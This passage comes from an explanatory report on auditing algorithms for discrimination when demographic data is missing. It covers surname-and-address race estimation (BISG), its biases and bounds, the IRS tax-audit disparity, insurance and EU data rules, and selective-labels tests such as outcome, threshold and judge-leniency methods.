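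Reducing the worst group's errors can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of one group and 30% of another, and retraining brings this to 3% and 25%. The second group now has fewer errors, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 22. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) confirms that improving worst-case performance doesn't guarantee smaller differences between groups, although some studies find that it does reduce them.

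A method that directly targets the gap between groups can narrow it largely by making predictions worse for everyone. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several methods on US census survey data. One of them, which sets separate cut-offs for each group to equalise error rates, narrowed gaps but reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex.

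Worst-group methods may be most useful for combinations of attributes that nobody thought to protect. *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs* (Davidson and Ravi, 2025) examines a system that flags unusual faces in celebrity photographs. Its designers had trained it to be fair on each labelled attribute separately. The system treated 39% of two-attribute combinations unfairly without that training and 48% with it. For three-attribute combinations, the share was 49% without the training and 64% with it. Davidson and Ravi could search these combinations directly because the photographs were labelled, but the three-attribute search still took 16 hours of computing.

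A newer method, from *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), divides people into groups while training a separate model for each. It aims for every group to do at least as well with its own model as it would with a shared one or another group's. In most tests with more than two groups, it came closer to this aim and predicted more accurately than a version that formed the groups by ordinary clustering. This suggests that grouping people by similarity, as HBAC does, overlooks information about who needs different treatment. But the tests measured how well the models performed, not whether the learned groups correspond to ethnicity or any other protected attribute.

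Auditors may not be able to tell which group is worst off. Tomar had complete data on race and sex and compared runs of the same audit that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of people. In 58% of the comparisons, a different combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy. Many groups had similar accuracy, so small changes could reorder them. Auditors who report a worst-off cluster should therefore repeat the analysis with other seeds and samples, and report how often the same people are in that cluster.

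## Estimating people's group from names, addresses and other proxies

Most lenders and insurers lack the data on race that Tomar had, but they do know their customers' names and addresses, which are proxies for ethnicity. An auditor can use these to estimate the probability that each customer belongs to each group, then compare the company's decisions across groups. Many guesses about individuals will be wrong, but the comparison may still be accurate, depending on how the auditor uses the probabilities and whether the errors are related to the company's decisions.

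American law has made such estimates common. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that US lenders must record the race of mortgage applicants but generally may not collect it for car loans or credit cards. Discrimination in those loans is still illegal, so regulators have estimated race instead. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates to support a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. Republican congressional staff called the method "junk science".

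### From a surname and an address to a probability

The method was Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues had developed for health research. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname with figures on where each group lives. For a person with surname *s* in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) P(*g* | *r*′)

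where P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's national population living in the area, and the sum covers all groups.

Suppose there are only two groups, and that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An area is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. For someone there with that surname,

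P(Black) = (0.5 × 0.0003) / (0.5 × 0.0003 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.75

The area can have more white residents than Black ones. In a country with 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, it would have 12,000 Black residents and 20,000 white ones. The probability is still 75% because a surname held by equal numbers of Black and white people is five times as common among Black people as among white people.

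A later version, BIFSG, adds first names by multiplying each term by P(*f* | *r*), the share of group *r* with first name *f*. Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which isn't quite true because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The census also covers all of an area's residents, and the ones who apply for loans may not be typical.

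### Assigning people to their likeliest group

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to assign each person to their most likely group. Xin and colleagues did this with BIFSG for 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race when they registered. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black, but only 65% of Black voters received that label, while 32% were labelled white. This method can miss a group entirely. If everyone in a town has a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white, the auditor will count no Black residents.

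Wrong labels can also distort the gap between groups. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an example in which a bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one:

| Neighbourhood | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 |
| Low income | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 |

The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the neighbourhoods would assign everyone in the rich one to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B. The approval rates would then seem to be 100% and 0%.

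More data would not correct this. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that the estimate converges to the approval rate among people labelled as members of a group, which can differ from the rate among its actual members.

The alternative is to count each person partly in each group. In the example, each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, and the weights are reversed in the poor one. Group A's estimated approval rate is then (100 × 0.7) / (100 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3), or 70%, and group B's is 30%, both equal to the true rates.

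### When weighting gives the right answer

Let *Y* be 1 if the bank approves an applicant and 0 if it doesn't, let *A* be the applicant's group and let *Z* be the proxy. The true approval rate of group *u* is E[1(*A* = *u*)*Y*] / P(*A* = *u*), where 1(*A* = *u*) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. By the definition of covariance, among people with the same proxy,

E[1(*A* = *u*)*Y* | *Z*] = P(*A* = *u* | *Z*) E[*Y* | *Z*] + Cov(1(*A* = *u*), *Y* | *Z*)

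Weighting keeps the first term on the right and drops the second. Averaging over all applicants gives the error:

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(*A* = *u*), *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*A* = *u*)

The estimate is therefore unbiased if group and outcome are uncorrelated, on average, among people with the same proxy. This holds in the two-neighbourhood example because the bank treats everyone in the same neighbourhood alike.

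The condition fails in the cases that worry auditors most. Suppose an area is half Black and half white, all its applicants share one surname, and the bank approves 80% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black ones. Each applicant's estimated probability of being Black is 50%, so weighting gives an approval rate of 60% for both groups, even though the actual gap is 40 points.

Weighting can also overstate a gap. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the bank approves more people in the rich neighbourhood but slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points in favour of group A. Weighting gives about 18 points, and assigning everyone to their most likely group gives 46.

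Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications in which applicants reported their own race. Their only proxy was the racial make-up of each census tract. Weighting understated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while hard assignment overstated them. Hard assignment relied mainly on Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated, and lenders approved these applicants less often than those in other tracts.

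Some auditors try to limit mistakes by classifying only people whose probability exceeds a threshold. In the mortgage data, this made the overstatement worse. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%, and those still classified came from an even less typical set of neighbourhoods. The error was smaller at 50% partly because two opposing errors happened to offset each other.

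### Comparing surnames within an area

Another approach compares people who live in the same area but have different surnames. Suppose that 20% of the applicants with one surname are Black and the bank approves 56% of them, while 80% of those with another surname are Black and the bank approves 44%. If surnames have no other connection with approval, the approval rates *B* and *W* for Black and white applicants must satisfy

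0.2*B* + 0.8*W* = 56 and 0.8*B* + 0.2*W* = 44

The solution is an approval rate of 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a gap of 20 points. With equal numbers of each surname, weighting would give a gap of only 7 points. Fitting a straight line to approval against the probability of being Black also gives a gap of 20 points, because approval falls by 12 points as the probability rises by 0.6, and 12 / 0.6 = 20.

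*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), by McCartan and colleagues, builds this idea into a statistical model called BIRDiE. They used it to study which racial groups claim the US tax deduction for mortgage interest. The model assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics.

That assumption can fail when a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, because her surname then reflects his race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) argues that if these women also differ in the outcome, such as how often they vote, the errors don't average out. According to the paper, this bias is likely to persist in BIRDiE.

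Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, tested the straight-line approach on 464,700 voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. He estimated how often each group had voted in five general elections compared with white voters in the same precinct, using only surnames as the proxy. The gaps below are in standard deviations:

| Group | Self-reported race | Surname probabilities | Likeliest group |
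|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

The typical error was 0.042 with probabilities and 0.082 with hard labels. But the probabilities missed most of the small gap for Black voters. Kurbucz attributes this to using national surname figures for a single county.

Hard labels can also make a wrong estimate look precise. In one of Kurbucz's simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from hard labels were 39% narrower than the correct ones and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

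A proxy that predicts group membership well can still be a bad choice if it directly affects the outcome. Kurbucz estimated racial gaps in income using a model that predicted race from details such as occupation and family relationships. The estimate for one combination of gaps was more than seven times too large, probably because occupation affects income regardless of race. A bank that uses income or job type to estimate race could make the same mistake.

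### What names and addresses cannot rule out

Each of these estimates depends on an assumption about people who share a proxy. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, worked out what an auditor can conclude without one. If a share *p* of the applicants in an area are Black and the bank approves a share *q* of all applicants there, the share who are both Black and approved must satisfy

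max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(Black and approved) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

Suppose 100 people apply, 75 of them Black and 25 white, and the bank approves 60. If it approved all the white applicants, it approved 35 of the 75 Black applicants, or 46.7%. If it approved no white applicants, it approved 60 of the 75 Black applicants, or 80%. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anything from 53 points in favour of white applicants to 80 points in favour of Black applicants.

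To find the lower bound for a whole bank, the auditor adds up the lowest possible number of Black approvals in each area, or each combination of surname and area, and divides by the total number of Black applicants. The highest possible numbers give the upper bound. A better proxy narrows the range. If 98 of the 100 applicants were Black, the approval rate for Black applicants would have to be between 59% and 61%. Having more applicants in each area doesn't narrow the range.

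Kallus and colleagues tried this on 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both as proxies. The ranges all contained the true gap, but they were wide and all included zero. Adding income to county barely helped. The data had no surnames, so the study did not test BISG.

Stronger proxies gave clearer results in a medical example. The researchers used data on 4,891 patients to study a formula that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. With genetic variants closely linked to race as proxies, they found that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others, but the comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear.

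Some assumptions only narrow the range. In the lending example, if the auditor is confident that the bank doesn't favour Black applicants over their white neighbours, the approval rate for Black applicants can be no higher than the overall 60%, so its range narrows to between 46.7% and 60%. This rules out a disparity in favour of Black applicants, but the size of any disparity against them remains unknown.

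### Race and US tax audits

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used assumptions of this kind to study the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race. They applied BIFSG to about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. The bounds from Kallus and colleagues' method were too wide to show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

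Elzayn and colleagues therefore calculated the gap in two ways, by weighting and by fitting a straight line. Let *Y* indicate an audit, *B* whether the taxpayer is Black and *b* the estimated probability of being Black. With accurate probabilities and a large sample,

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

straight-line gap = true gap + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. This could happen because Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and unmarried taxpayers may be more likely to face audits over the children they claim. The second covariance is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black face more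 audits. This could happen because distinctively Black names are associated with lower incomes, which could lead to more audits.

The researchers checked both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that listed race. Both covariances were positive. The check is less direct for the rest of the country, where names, neighbourhoods and audits may be related differently.

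The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, in a year when the IRS audited about 0.54% of all returns. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites an academic study that attributed 78% of the estimated disparity to audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Among people claiming the credit, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others, so differences in who claims it cannot fully explain the disparity.

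To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show underpaid tax even among people the IRS would not normally have chosen. In their simulations, selecting claimants by looking for overclaimed credits, as the IRS's main programme for auditing these claims did, led to more audits of Black claimants. Looking instead for the largest total amount of underpaid tax led to fewer audits of Black claimants than of others, because many of the largest underpayments came from non-Black people who had hidden business income.

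The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that the IRS had introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots, one of which looks at business expenses, following Elzayn and colleagues' findings. But the IRS had no results yet and had not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. It agreed to use BIFSG to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

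The IRS had also cut the number of audits of people claiming the credit. That spares some Black taxpayers an audit, but if the IRS selects the remaining cases the same way, the ratio between the groups could stay the same. A useful goal would therefore cover both the number of audits and the ratio. The IRS would also need to report a range, because switching estimation methods could look like progress.

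### Perceived race on Airbnb

Airbnb hosts see a guest's first name and usually a photograph, so they can discriminate only according to the race they perceive. Project Lighthouse, which Airbnb launched in 2020 with the civil-rights group Color Of Change, therefore measures perceived race. An outside partner looks at the names and photographs of US users who haven't opted out and records the race it thinks others would perceive.

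To protect privacy, Airbnb removes account identifiers from the data it analyses and alters some records so that each looks the same as several others. This makes it harder to link a label to a person, but it also obscures some of the differences Airbnb wants to measure.

Airbnb's 2022 report found that in 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. The impact ratio is 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold, but guests perceived as Black failed almost one and a half times as often (8.6% compared with 5.9%). These figures don't show how much of the difference came from hosts' prejudice, since the groups may have tried to book different homes or had different numbers of reviews.

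Airbnb's labels would be less useful for an algorithm that doesn't use photographs. If a lender's model uses postcodes, the disparity depends on where people of each race live, not on what race a stranger would perceive them to be. Self-reported race, or a good estimate of it, is then a better measure.

### Colorado's test for insurers

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023, the state's insurance regulator published a draft test for life insurers. Each year, an insurer would estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, then compare approvals and premiums across groups, adjusting for policy type and size and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. If a gap was statistically significant and above a set size, the insurer would have to find out which data had contributed to it.

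The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, presented its own draft in June 2024. It allowed more choice of methods and adjusted for the outputs of the insurer's model. That adjustment could hide the disparity the regulator wants to find. If a model gives Black applicants worse risk scores and premiums depend only on those scores, people with the same score pay the same premium. The test would show no disparity even though Black applicants paid more on average.

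Xin and colleagues' results show why the regulator's version could also mislead. They assigned each of the North Carolina voters the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and gender in their ZIP code. When voters were grouped by self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. When they were grouped by their most likely race or ethnicity according to BIFSG, the gap was $3.42. For Hispanic voters, the proxy reduced the gap from $3.55 to $3.32.

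Mislabelling had two opposing effects on the estimated gap for Black people. White people labelled Black lowered the average premium for that label, which by itself would have reduced the gap to $1.71. But white people in mostly Black ZIP codes are more likely to be labelled Black and may also face higher premiums because of where they live, which would raise the estimate. The proxy still overstated the gap after adjustment for age, gender and local economic conditions, giving $2.27 compared with $1.74 for self-reported race.

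These premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, so a life insurer's results could be distorted differently. An insurer could learn more by testing its method on people whose race it knows. It could also report the weighted and straight-line estimates together, as Elzayn and colleagues did. The true gap is sure to lie between those estimates only if the two covariances have the same sign.

Colorado's separate rules on how insurers govern and document such models first applied to life insurance, and the regulator extended them to car and health insurance in October 2025. New York took a looser approach to testing in a July 2024 circular. The state encourages insurers to check for disparities and allows them to infer race with accepted statistical methods, but it doesn't prescribe a test or expect them to collect more data on protected groups.

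### Asking people directly

Asking customers for their ethnicity would avoid most of these calculations. It would also give them a say, whereas they may never know if their bank estimates their race from their surname. Direct questions matter most for groups that proxies identify badly. In the North Carolina data, BIFSG correctly labelled only 13% of voters in the category that included Native Americans and people of more than one race. An audit based on those labels could provide little evidence of how a company treats people in that category.

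But a company that holds ethnicity data can misuse or lose them. Kallus and colleagues note that many patients are reluctant to tell health insurers their race because they fear discrimination. Amina has reason to hesitate if the bank about to decide on her loan asks for her ethnicity. A promise to keep her answer from the loan officer may not reassure her. If people who distrust the bank refuse to answer, the audit may leave out those the bank has treated worst.

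Estimating people's group reduces the need to ask them, but it doesn't remove the privacy problem. A list of customers with their probable ethnicity is sensitive even if some entries are wrong, and a wrong entry could harm someone if it reached the people making decisions. However, the IRS did not record race, and its audits were still not even-handed.

One compromise is for a trusted intermediary to hold demographic data and run tests for companies. Xin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that discusses this option. The company would receive the results without learning anyone's ethnicity. People would still have to trust the intermediary, which would need safeguards against publishing figures for very small groups.

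A bank could also ask only a random sample of its applicants. If 2,000 answered and 200 belonged to Amina's group, the margin of error for that group's approval rate would be about 7 points when the rate is near 50%, which is too large to detect a small disparity. But the bank could also use the answers to check the probabilities it assigns to everyone else and to see whether neighbours with similar names receive different decisions. Elzayn and colleagues used voter records for much the same purpose.

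### European law on ethnicity data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of ethnicity data, with several exceptions. One is explicit consent, which must be freely given, so a bank would have to show that customers could refuse without affecting their loans. Another is substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides a basis for it.

Using surnames probably doesn't get around the restriction. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a protected characteristic only indirectly. That case concerned a spouse's name, which could reveal someone's sexual orientation. A bank that uses surnames to calculate each customer's probable ethnicity is deliberately making this kind of inference.

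The AI Act's original exception for detecting and correcting bias, in Article 10(5), applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. Providers may use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A provider is usually the company that develops a system, so the exception doesn't clearly help a bank that buys its scores from a vendor.

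In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would extend the exception to deploying organisations and to systems outside the high-risk category. It would also replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems, although the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test. The final amendment took effect in July 2026, and a bank that buys its scores should check both points in the adopted text before relying on the exception.

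The Dutch student-grant audit avoided much of this difficulty by using group totals from Statistics Netherlands. A private bank may have no similar arrangement with a statistics office. Its auditors could use published census figures for each area, but would then have to estimate how the bank treated different groups within the same neighbourhood.

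## Judging decisions when the outcomes of refused people are unknown

Suppose Amina's bank did record every applicant's ethnicity. It could then compare approval rates exactly, but it still couldn't tell how often it refuses people who would have repaid, because only people who received a loan have a repayment record. This is called the selective labels problem, and courts have it too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a defendant doesn't pay bail and stays in jail, nobody observes what they would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation. Testing a new AI system on old records doesn't avoid the problem. Those records come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out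 in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

In the following example, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a bank for loans. The bank approves 800 people in group A and 500 in group B, and 5% of the borrowers in each group default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 760 | 475 |
| Approved, defaulted | 40 | 25 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 500 |

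An auditor wants to know what share of the creditworthy applicants in each group the bank approved. If none of the 200 refused applicants in group A would have repaid, the bank approved all the creditworthy ones. If all 200 would have repaid, it approved 760 of 960 creditworthy applicants, or 79%. For group B, the share could be anywhere from 49% (475 of 975) to 100%. The bank may therefore be treating creditworthy people in both groups alike or favouring either group.

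Less extreme guesses still lead to different answers. If 40% of the refused applicants in both groups would have repaid, the bank approved 90% of the creditworthy people in group A and 70% in group B. If the figure is 40% in group A but 10% in group B, the bank approved 90% in both. The auditor would be just as uncertain with a million applicants and the same percentages.

Leaving out the refused applicants makes matters worse because the gap in this measure is always zero among accepted people, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. The bank approved everyone in its file of borrowers, so it approved every creditworthy person in the file. An auditor who ran a standard fairness test on that file would find no gap at any bank.

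### Comparing how often approved people succeed

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs only the outcomes of approved people. If a bank demands more of group B, the members of group B who get loans should be unusually safe borrowers. A higher repayment rate in group B therefore suggests a double standard. In the example, 95% of borrowers in each group repaid, so this outcome test shows no sign of a double standard.

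The test can easily miss a double standard because it compares averages, whereas a bank's standard is the highest risk it accepts. Suppose a bank approves 800 people in group A, of whom 600 have a 99% chance of repaying and 200 have an 83% chance. On average, 760 of them, or 95%, will repay. In group B, the bank approves 500 people who each have a 95% chance and refuses 200 who each have a 90% chance. The expected default rate is 5% in both groups, even though the bank refused people in group B who were safer than some of those it approved in group A.

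The test can also raise a false alarm. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, while Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. The police search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, so they seem to search Black drivers on weaker evidence, even though they apply the same threshold to everyone. This distortion, called infra-marginality, comes from people whose chance of carrying contraband is well above the threshold.

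When a bank uses a scoring model, it has a record of every score, so an auditor can compare borrowers who scored just above the cut-off of 620. Suppose the model takes forty points off for Amina's postcode, although the postcode has no bearing on repayment. Borrowers from there who score 620 should then repay about as often as borrowers from elsewhere who score 660. This comparison may involve few borrowers, and it doesn't show how many people well below the cut-off would have repaid.

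### Requiring two tests to agree

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes combining the outcome test with a comparison of approval rates. The combined test indicates discrimination against group B only if the bank approves applicants from that group less often and those it approves repay more often. The bank in the example approves group B less often, but repayment rates are equal, so the result is inconclusive.

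The combined test assumes that group B's share of applicants either rises steadily or falls steadily as the chance of repaying increases. Suppose this holds and the bank does not set a higher bar for group B. If group B is the more creditworthy group, its approval rate can't be lower than group A's. If it is the less creditworthy group, its borrowers can't repay more often than group A's. So under this assumption, if group B has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the bank must be setting a higher bar for it.

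The condition can fail when risk is easier to judge in one group than in the other. Simoiu and colleagues had given an example in which the same search and success rates can result from bias against either group. Police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers. Both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers, which would exist if the police searched red drivers whose chance of carrying contraband was at least 30% and blue drivers whose chance was at least 35%. But if the chances vary more widely among blue drivers, the same four percentages can arise with a threshold of 25% for blue drivers, which would mean the police were biased against them.

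Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those data, their test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination. However, the loan data contained repayment outcomes only for people who received loans, so the check on those data omitted refused applicants, as do the audits it is meant to support. Gaebler and Goel also point out that a lender may find one group harder to judge because the lender ignores useful information about that group, as American lenders did when they refused loans to whole neighbourhoods.

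They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops that 56 Californian agencies made in 2022. Discrimination in searches means searching members of a group on weaker evidence, so the test indicates it when officers search a group more often but with less success. It indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive at nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated bias against white people, compared with Black people, at about a third of the agencies. The combined test doesn't measure the size of a double standard, and an inconclusive result doesn't rule one out.

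### Estimating the standard itself

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the search threshold for each group directly, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Their threshold test assumes that an officer estimates a driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches if it exceeds a threshold, which can differ by race and department. It also assumes that the chances for each racial group in each department follow a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and is described here by two numbers, the average and how tightly the chances cluster around it.

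This leaves three unknowns for each group in each department, but the records provide only two figures, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that found something. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 figures. The researchers therefore assumed that the numbers for race *r* in department *d* combine an effect of race with an effect of the department:

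average = logit⁻¹(φᵣ + φ_d) and clustering = exp(λᵣ + λ_d)

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. This reduces the unknowns to 606. It also means that race changes the odds of carrying contraband by the same factor in every department, which may not be true.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
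| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Police seem to have searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers. The estimated threshold for searching Asian drivers is close to that for white drivers, and the margins of error overlap, though the outcome test would have indicated bias against Asian drivers too.

The two methods disagreed most clearly in Raleigh. Police found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which suggests that they searched white drivers on less evidence. The threshold test estimated the opposite, that police would search Black drivers at a 6% chance of finding contraband and white drivers at 9%. Simoiu and colleagues think their own test's result is more plausible, partly because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer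 seeing suspected contraband. Such searches find contraband more often than others, so they would have raised the overall rate for Black drivers.

The model reproduced the actual search rates almost perfectly, but different thresholds can produce the same rates, so the match can't confirm the thresholds. Gaebler and Goel, one of whom helped develop the threshold test, write that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that using the test takes considerable statistical knowledge. To use it, a bank would also need many branches that set their own standards, because a single central model would provide too few figures.

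### Lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random. If two judges see similar defendants and one releases more of them, the lenient judge's records include people whom the strict judge would have jailed, and show how they behaved after release. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used this difference in leniency to compare an algorithm with judges in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

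Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 20 the algorithm rates riskiest, and compare the behaviour of the remaining 70 with that of the strict judge's 70. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers have used this method, known as contraction, to show that algorithms can do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. The method can't test an algorithm that would release more than 90% of defendants, and it is only approximate because the algorithm might have released some of the ten people the lenient judge jailed.

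*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studied 595,186 cases that 268 judges in New York City handled between 2008 and 2013. After adjustment for the court and the time, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The paper used differences between judges to measure the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

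This doesn't require knowing how each jailed defendant would have behaved. An estimate of the average for each race is enough, as the bank's case shows:

share of creditworthy applicants approved = (approval rate × repayment rate among borrowers) / share of all applicants who would repay

The bank knows both figures in the numerator. For group A, their product is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If 84% of all applicants in group A would repay, the bank approved 0.76 / 0.84, or about 90%, of the creditworthy applicants.

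If a bail judge released everyone, researchers could directly observe the share of defendants who missed court or were rearrested. No judge did, so Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against that share among the defendants the judge released, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Their preferred estimate was that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. They used these estimates to calculate release rates by race for defendants who would and wouldn't do so, then averaged the two racial gaps, weighting each gap by that group's share of defendants.

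After adjusting for differences in risk, 4.2 points of the original 6.8-point gap remained, or 62%. Two other ways of extending the trend left 5.4 points, or 79%. Differences in risk therefore explain less than half of the gap. About 87% of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the gap tended to be larger among stricter judges.

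Also adjusting for criminal history and type of charge, as many analysts would have done, reduced the estimate from 4.2 points to 3.5. Arnold and colleagues consider this misleading because part of the disparity can arise through those characteristics. If judges give old arrests too much weight, and Black defendants have more of them, comparing only people with equal records hides the resulting disparity.

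Extending the trend beyond the most lenient judges is the riskiest step. To check it, the researchers predicted every defendant's misconduct from the case file and calculated the average for each race. They then tried to estimate those averages from released defendants alone. The 95% margin of error included the known average for Black defendants but narrowly missed the one for white defendants. Rearrests also depend on policing. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black defendants may seem riskier than they are, and too much of the gap will look justified.

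Differences between judges can also improve Becker's test. If one judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 20 of them misbehave, while another releases 72 and 21 misbehave, the two extra releases add one case of misconduct. That is a rate of 50%, although each judge's average is below 30%. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* compares white and Black defendants at this margin, where unbiased judges would accept the same risk from both groups. The calculation usually assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* examines how this assumption can fail when judges interpret evidence differently. Arnold and colleagues' method for measuring the overall gap doesn't need that assumption. It also captures judges' use of race as an accurate predictor of risk, which a test at the margin misses.

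Amina's bank can't copy these studies if it runs every application through one model with one cut-off. It would need loan officers who differ in leniency and receive applications at random, or several cut-offs that it assigns to applications at random.

### Approving some people at random

A bank can also lend to some refused applicants to learn how many would have repaid. Suppose it lends to 100 randomly chosen applicants from the 500 it refused in group B, and 40 of them repay. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so between 31% and 49% of all 500 would probably have repaid. The bank's usual process therefore approved between about 66% and 75% of the creditworthy people in group B, a much narrower range than the 49% to 100% possible without these loans.

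The drawback is that 60 people defaulted. The bank loses money, and the borrowers may end up with worse debts and a damaged credit record. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that an unbiased sample of this kind is costly to obtain. Lending only to people just below the cut-off would be cheaper but would reveal little about anyone further down. In bail cases, releasing people at random could endanger others.

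Random selection is easier to justify when the decision is whether to check someone, as in the random tax audits that Elzayn and colleagues used and the Dutch student finance agency's random sample. The main burden is that honest people have to put up with a check.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

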